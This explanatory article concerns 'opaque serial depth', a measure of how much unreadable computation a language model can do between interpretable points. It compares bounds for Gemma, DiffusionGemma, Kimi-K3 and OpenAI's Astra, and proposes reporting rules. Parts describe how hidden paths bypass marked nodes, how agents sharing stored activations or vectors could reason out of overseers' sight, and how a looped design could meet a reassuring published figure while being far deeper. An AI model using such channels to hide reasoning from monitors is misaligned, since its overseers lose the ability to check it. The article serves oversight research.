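In a transformer, it is easy to mark many nodes without cutting the long paths. Suppose a natural language autoencoder perfectly described Gemma 3 1B's activations after every layer, but only at the position where the model is about to write a token. The bound would fall only from 4,490 to 4,461, because a path could start at an earlier token, pass through 25 layers at that token's position, and reach the marked position by attention in the last layer. Marking those nodes would remove only the final normalisation and the scoring of the vocabulary from the path.

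Reading every position at a single layer would lower the bound more. Anthropic's autoencoders mostly read activations from about two thirds of the way up, which in this model would be after layer 17. Marking the residual stream there at every position would leave a stretch of 2,916 steps below it, so even a perfect translation of that layer would lower the bound by only about a third.

A path can also avoid the interpretable nodes by following the residual stream. Suppose researchers could interpret the output of the small network in every layer, but nothing else. Each layer adds that output to a vector that also carries everything from before, so a path can skip the small networks and continue through the attention operations. The bound, again calculated by adding up the parts, would still be 2,878.

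The same problem arises when AI agents share memory. If they exchange stored activations as well as readable messages, marking the messages as interpretable does not cut the path through the activations.

### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma passes both tokens and self-conditioning vectors between rounds of revision. Marking only the tokens as interpretable leaves a path through the vectors from the first round to the last, so the depth bound is the same as if nothing between the rounds were marked.

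Engels and colleagues used an automatic tool to calculate the depth bounds for a context of 256,000 tokens. The bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, DiffusionGemma's ordinary counterpart, is 21,235. DiffusionGemma's bound is 608,016 if the vectors count as opaque, which is 28.6 times as high as its counterpart's. If the experiments with restricted vectors are enough to count the vectors as interpretable, DiffusionGemma's bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times as high.

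The 608,016 assumes the maximum of 48 rounds. Engels and colleagues estimate that the usual 12 to 16 rounds reduce the depth to about a third. Their two totals allow a closer estimate. Going from 1 round to 48 adds 584,445 steps, or exactly 12,435 per extra round. The remaining 11,136 steps are presumably the initial pass over the prompt. For $R$ rounds with opaque vectors, this gives

$$11{,}136 + 12{,}435\,R$$

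| Rounds | Vectors | Bound | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Opaque | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| 16 | Opaque | About 210,000 | 9.9 |
| 12 | Opaque | About 160,000 | 7.6 |
| Any number | Interpretable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

So in ordinary use, the disputed decision changes the depth by a factor of about 7 to 9 rather than 26.

Readers learn more from both multiples, with the confidence in each, than from an average. Someone who is 80% confident that the vectors are interpretable could calculate an expected multiple of 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 28.6 = 6.6. But the correct multiple is 1.1 if the vectors are readable enough to serve as a bottleneck and 28.6 if they aren't, so 6.6 is wrong either way.

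The multiples are also uncertain. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 share the same underlying transformer, yet one extra round of DiffusionGemma adds 12,435 steps, while the bound for Gemma 4 is 21,235. Part of the difference may come from the number of tokens each calculation handles at once, or the tool's bound may be looser for one model than for the other. If a single pass of Gemma 4 were about as deep as one round, the worst-case multiple would be around 49, close to the factor of 48 from Engels and colleagues' general formula.

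### Different ways to count the same computation

People who agree on which nodes are interpretable can still get different depth estimates. Researchers have published three bounds for Gemma 3 1B, all with only the tokens marked as interpretable.

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic tool | 5,728 |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculation by hand | 4,490 |
| Redwood Research's calculation with more powerful steps | 1,954 |

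The automatic tool reads the list of operations in a model's code and adds up their depths. It takes a few seconds, while a calculation by hand can take hours, but it misses some shortcuts. For example, a network often adds up six products and then adds a constant. The tool counts 1 step for the products, 3 for the sum and 1 for the constant. A person would notice that adding seven numbers also takes 3 steps, so including the constant in the sum removes the extra step.

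These missed shortcuts make the tool's bounds 27% to 29% higher than the hand calculations for all four sizes of Gemma 3. The error therefore mostly cancels in comparisons between models from the same family. The largest Gemma 3 is about 2.6 times as deep as the smallest by either method.

The lowest depth estimate comes from the version of Sheffield and colleagues' work that Redwood Research posted on its website in September 2026. They call their measure *NLS depth*, after the natural-language-rooted nodes that separate opaque stretches. A computation has NLS depth of at most $D$ if some circuit of at most $10^{26}$ steps can carry it out with no opaque path longer than $D$.

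Allowing any function of two 32-bit values as a step permits several savings. One step can multiply two activations by fixed weights, add the results and apply a ReLU, which takes three steps under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules. Gemma's activations have only 16 bits, so two fit into one value, and the first round of a sum can combine four numbers instead of two. The circuit can also work out the scaling factors for a normalisation while it does other things. A layer with short-range attention then takes 73 steps, a layer with full attention takes 79, and the output takes 32:

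$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954$$

The 32 steps include choosing the most likely token from the vocabulary, which the calculation by hand leaves out. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and texts of $S$ tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

For Gemma 3 1B this comes to 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, very close to the detailed result.

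The highest of the three bounds is 2.9 times the lowest. That is a large difference when comparing figures from different companies, but the choice of nodes has a much larger effect. Under Redwood Research's rules, too, marking the residual stream after every layer as interpretable would cut the bound to about 80, and leaving 1,000 tokens of reasoning unmarked would raise it to about 2 million.

Comparisons between different kinds of model are less reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used their tool on a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It had about 11 billion active parameters and a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that such models are probably shallower. But it had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they measured it on texts of 512 tokens instead of 128,000. In contrast, Engels and colleagues report a higher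 bound for the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B (21,235) than for the larger Gemma 4 31B (13,750), which is not a mixture-of-experts model. The tool may count steps in assigning tokens to experts that a person would simplify.

### Depth without much reasoning

Sheffield and colleagues found that NLS depth closely follows the number of layers in most open models, but not in DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi-K3.

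In each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs two normalisations that repeatedly rescale a small table of numbers. Each normalisation adds 100 steps to the depth estimate, so together they add 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in the measure. Each normalisation takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't be where the model makes a plan.

However, when Redwood Research ignored these normalisations, the longest remaining path was only 25% shorter, so the flaw is real but explains only about a quarter of the model's depth. Since the full depth is at least 12,200 steps, at least 9,150 remain, or 150 per layer. Other operations evidently run in parallel with the normalisations and are nearly as deep.

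One possible fix is to let each step take in more bits, so that a whole normalisation counts as one step. The rules would then also have to prevent a small learned part of the network from counting as a single step. Another possible fix is to weight each path by the amount of computation along it. Redwood Research suggests that, until someone works out such a measure, companies argue for exceptions case by case. They could do this by disclosing only how much computation the disputed operation does and how many learned parameters it uses.

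Kimi-K3 is a harder case. Some of its layers replace standard attention with a memory that the model updates after every token. In a general recurrent network, the depth grows with the length of the text because each update uses the one before. But the updates in Kimi-K3 have a special form that lets a circuit combine them in pairs, as it would to add up a list of numbers.

Suppose a simpler memory halves its stored number at each update and then adds the new one. Two updates in a row divide the stored number by four and add an amount that depends only on the two new numbers, so a circuit can merge the two updates into one before the stored number has been computed. Repeatedly merging in pairs reduces a million updates to one in about 20 rounds.

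Kimi-K3 is therefore only moderately deeper than a standard transformer of its size. Redwood Research considers the extra depth somewhat concerning, but probably less concerning than the same depth from additional layers. Two models with equal NLS depth may therefore differ in how much hidden reasoning they can do.

### When depth grows with the length of the answer

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give formulas for how depth grows in different designs, leaving out constant factors. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the length of the vectors, $T$ the number of tokens and $K$ the number of reasoning steps.

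| Design | Marked nodes | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | All tokens | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| General recurrent network | All tokens | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens | All drafts | The depth of one round |
| Continuous chain of thought | Prompt and answer | $K L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Stored opaque memory | All tokens | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

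The most important distinction is whether depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length or in proportion to the length itself. If the text becomes a thousand times as long, logarithmic growth adds about ten steps to each sum over the tokens, while proportional growth makes the opaque stretch a thousand times as long.

The depth of a looped transformer depends on its design. In the basic design, it equals the depth of one loop times the number of loops, and the count restarts after each token. A model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary model with 120 layers.

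In the variant that shares stored activations between loops, by contrast, computation can build up across tokens without going through a written word. Suppose a model makes 10 passes through its loop for each token but has room to store the activations of only 5. The sixth pass then overwrites what the first one stored. When the model starts on the next token, its first pass reads activations that contain the results of five passes on the previous token. Five passes later, the model stores new results that the first pass on the following token will read. Each token thus adds about five passes to the path. After 1,000 tokens the path is about 5,000 passes long, although the model makes only 10 passes on each token.

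The written tokens are marked in both designs, and someone reading the output could not tell the designs apart. They differ in which stored activations each pass can read.

### OpenAI's statement about Astra

Jakub Pachocki wrote on X on 2 September 2026 that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to the Chinese technology news report *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (IT之家, 2026). He wrote that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

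The statement is reassuring if he was counting from one written token to the next and if only tokens carry the results of later layers back to earlier ones. It would then rule out long reasoning in vectors of the kind Coconut allows, which could make a model hundreds or thousands of times as deep. But the statement alone doesn't establish either condition.

The model in the last example would satisfy the statement if someone counted only the passes for a single token and GPT-4 had the equivalent of 5 or more. Its depth would be hundreds of times greater if counted over a whole answer. There is no public evidence that Astra shares stored activations in this way, but the published figure would be the same if it did.

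The unit of depth is also unclear. IT之家 explains depth as the number of layers a model computes in sequence, while the measures from Google DeepMind and Redwood Research count elementary steps. The ratio between the depths of two ordinary transformers would be similar in either unit, but it could differ substantially if one of the models is like Kimi-K3.

Comparing Astra with GPT-4 is also difficult because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can only estimate it. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in writing has an NLS depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. GPT-4 is also not Astra's immediate predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models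 it replaced.

Whether a doubling matters depends on what one compares it with. It is tiny beside the increases that continuous reasoning could bring. But depth has grown slowly in ordinary transformers. Redwood Research found that in open models it rises with roughly the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If the number of active parameters grows with the square root of training compute, and compute grows fivefold each year, depth grows by a factor of

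$$5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$$

per year, and takes about three and a half years to double. A company that doubles depth by looping gets those years of growth at once.

Two models of the same depth can also differ in how much they work out before they write anything. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps, as does pre-training that makes the model better at predicting text.

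Kahn reports that Pachocki promised more details of Astra's architecture. To give the factor of two a definite meaning, OpenAI would have to say which nodes it marked, whether any other path carries results from later layers back to earlier ones, how many loops the model may use, and how it counted depth in both models. OpenAI could disclose all of this without publishing the full design.

### Reporting a figure that others can use

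Redwood Research proposes a way for a company to report its model's depth without revealing trade secrets. The company would publish its method for calculating depth, apply it to some open models as well as its own, and report its own model's depth as a multiple of an open model's. If it used a rearrangement to lower its own figure, it would have to apply the same rearrangement to the open model. An outside evaluator could verify the result without seeing the architecture by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false claims.

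Multiples solve much of the problem with counting conventions, but they don't help with disputed nodes. For those, it is better to report a range, with a low figure for the case in which the disputed nodes are interpretable and a high one for the case in which they are not. For DiffusionGemma, a useful report might read:

With a context of 256,000 tokens, the bound is 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B if people can read the self-conditioning vectors, and 28.6 times if they can't. At the usual 12 to 16 rounds, the bound is about 8 to 10 times Gemma's if people can't read the vectors.

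Readers who accept the evidence about the vectors can use the first figure, and those who apply Sheffield and colleagues' rule can use the second. The two figures would normally be the same for a standard transformer with an ordinary chain of thought, because hardly anyone disputes which nodes to mark.

The depth estimate also depends on how people run the model. Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth used in practice the most important one to track. They also want to know how depth varies in normal use, and how deep the model could easily go while still performing well. That last measure matters for looped models, because a company might be able to raise the number of loops after publishing a reassuring figure. For models whose depth depends on the length of the text, they suggest that everyone could use a fixed length of a million tokens.

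Many copies of a model that share stored activations can do far more hidden work together than one copy can, even if the longest path hardly changes. Redwood Research therefore suggests also tracking the total computation that a group of models can do without exchanging anything readable, and asks companies to disclose whether their agents communicate in vectors or share stored activations.
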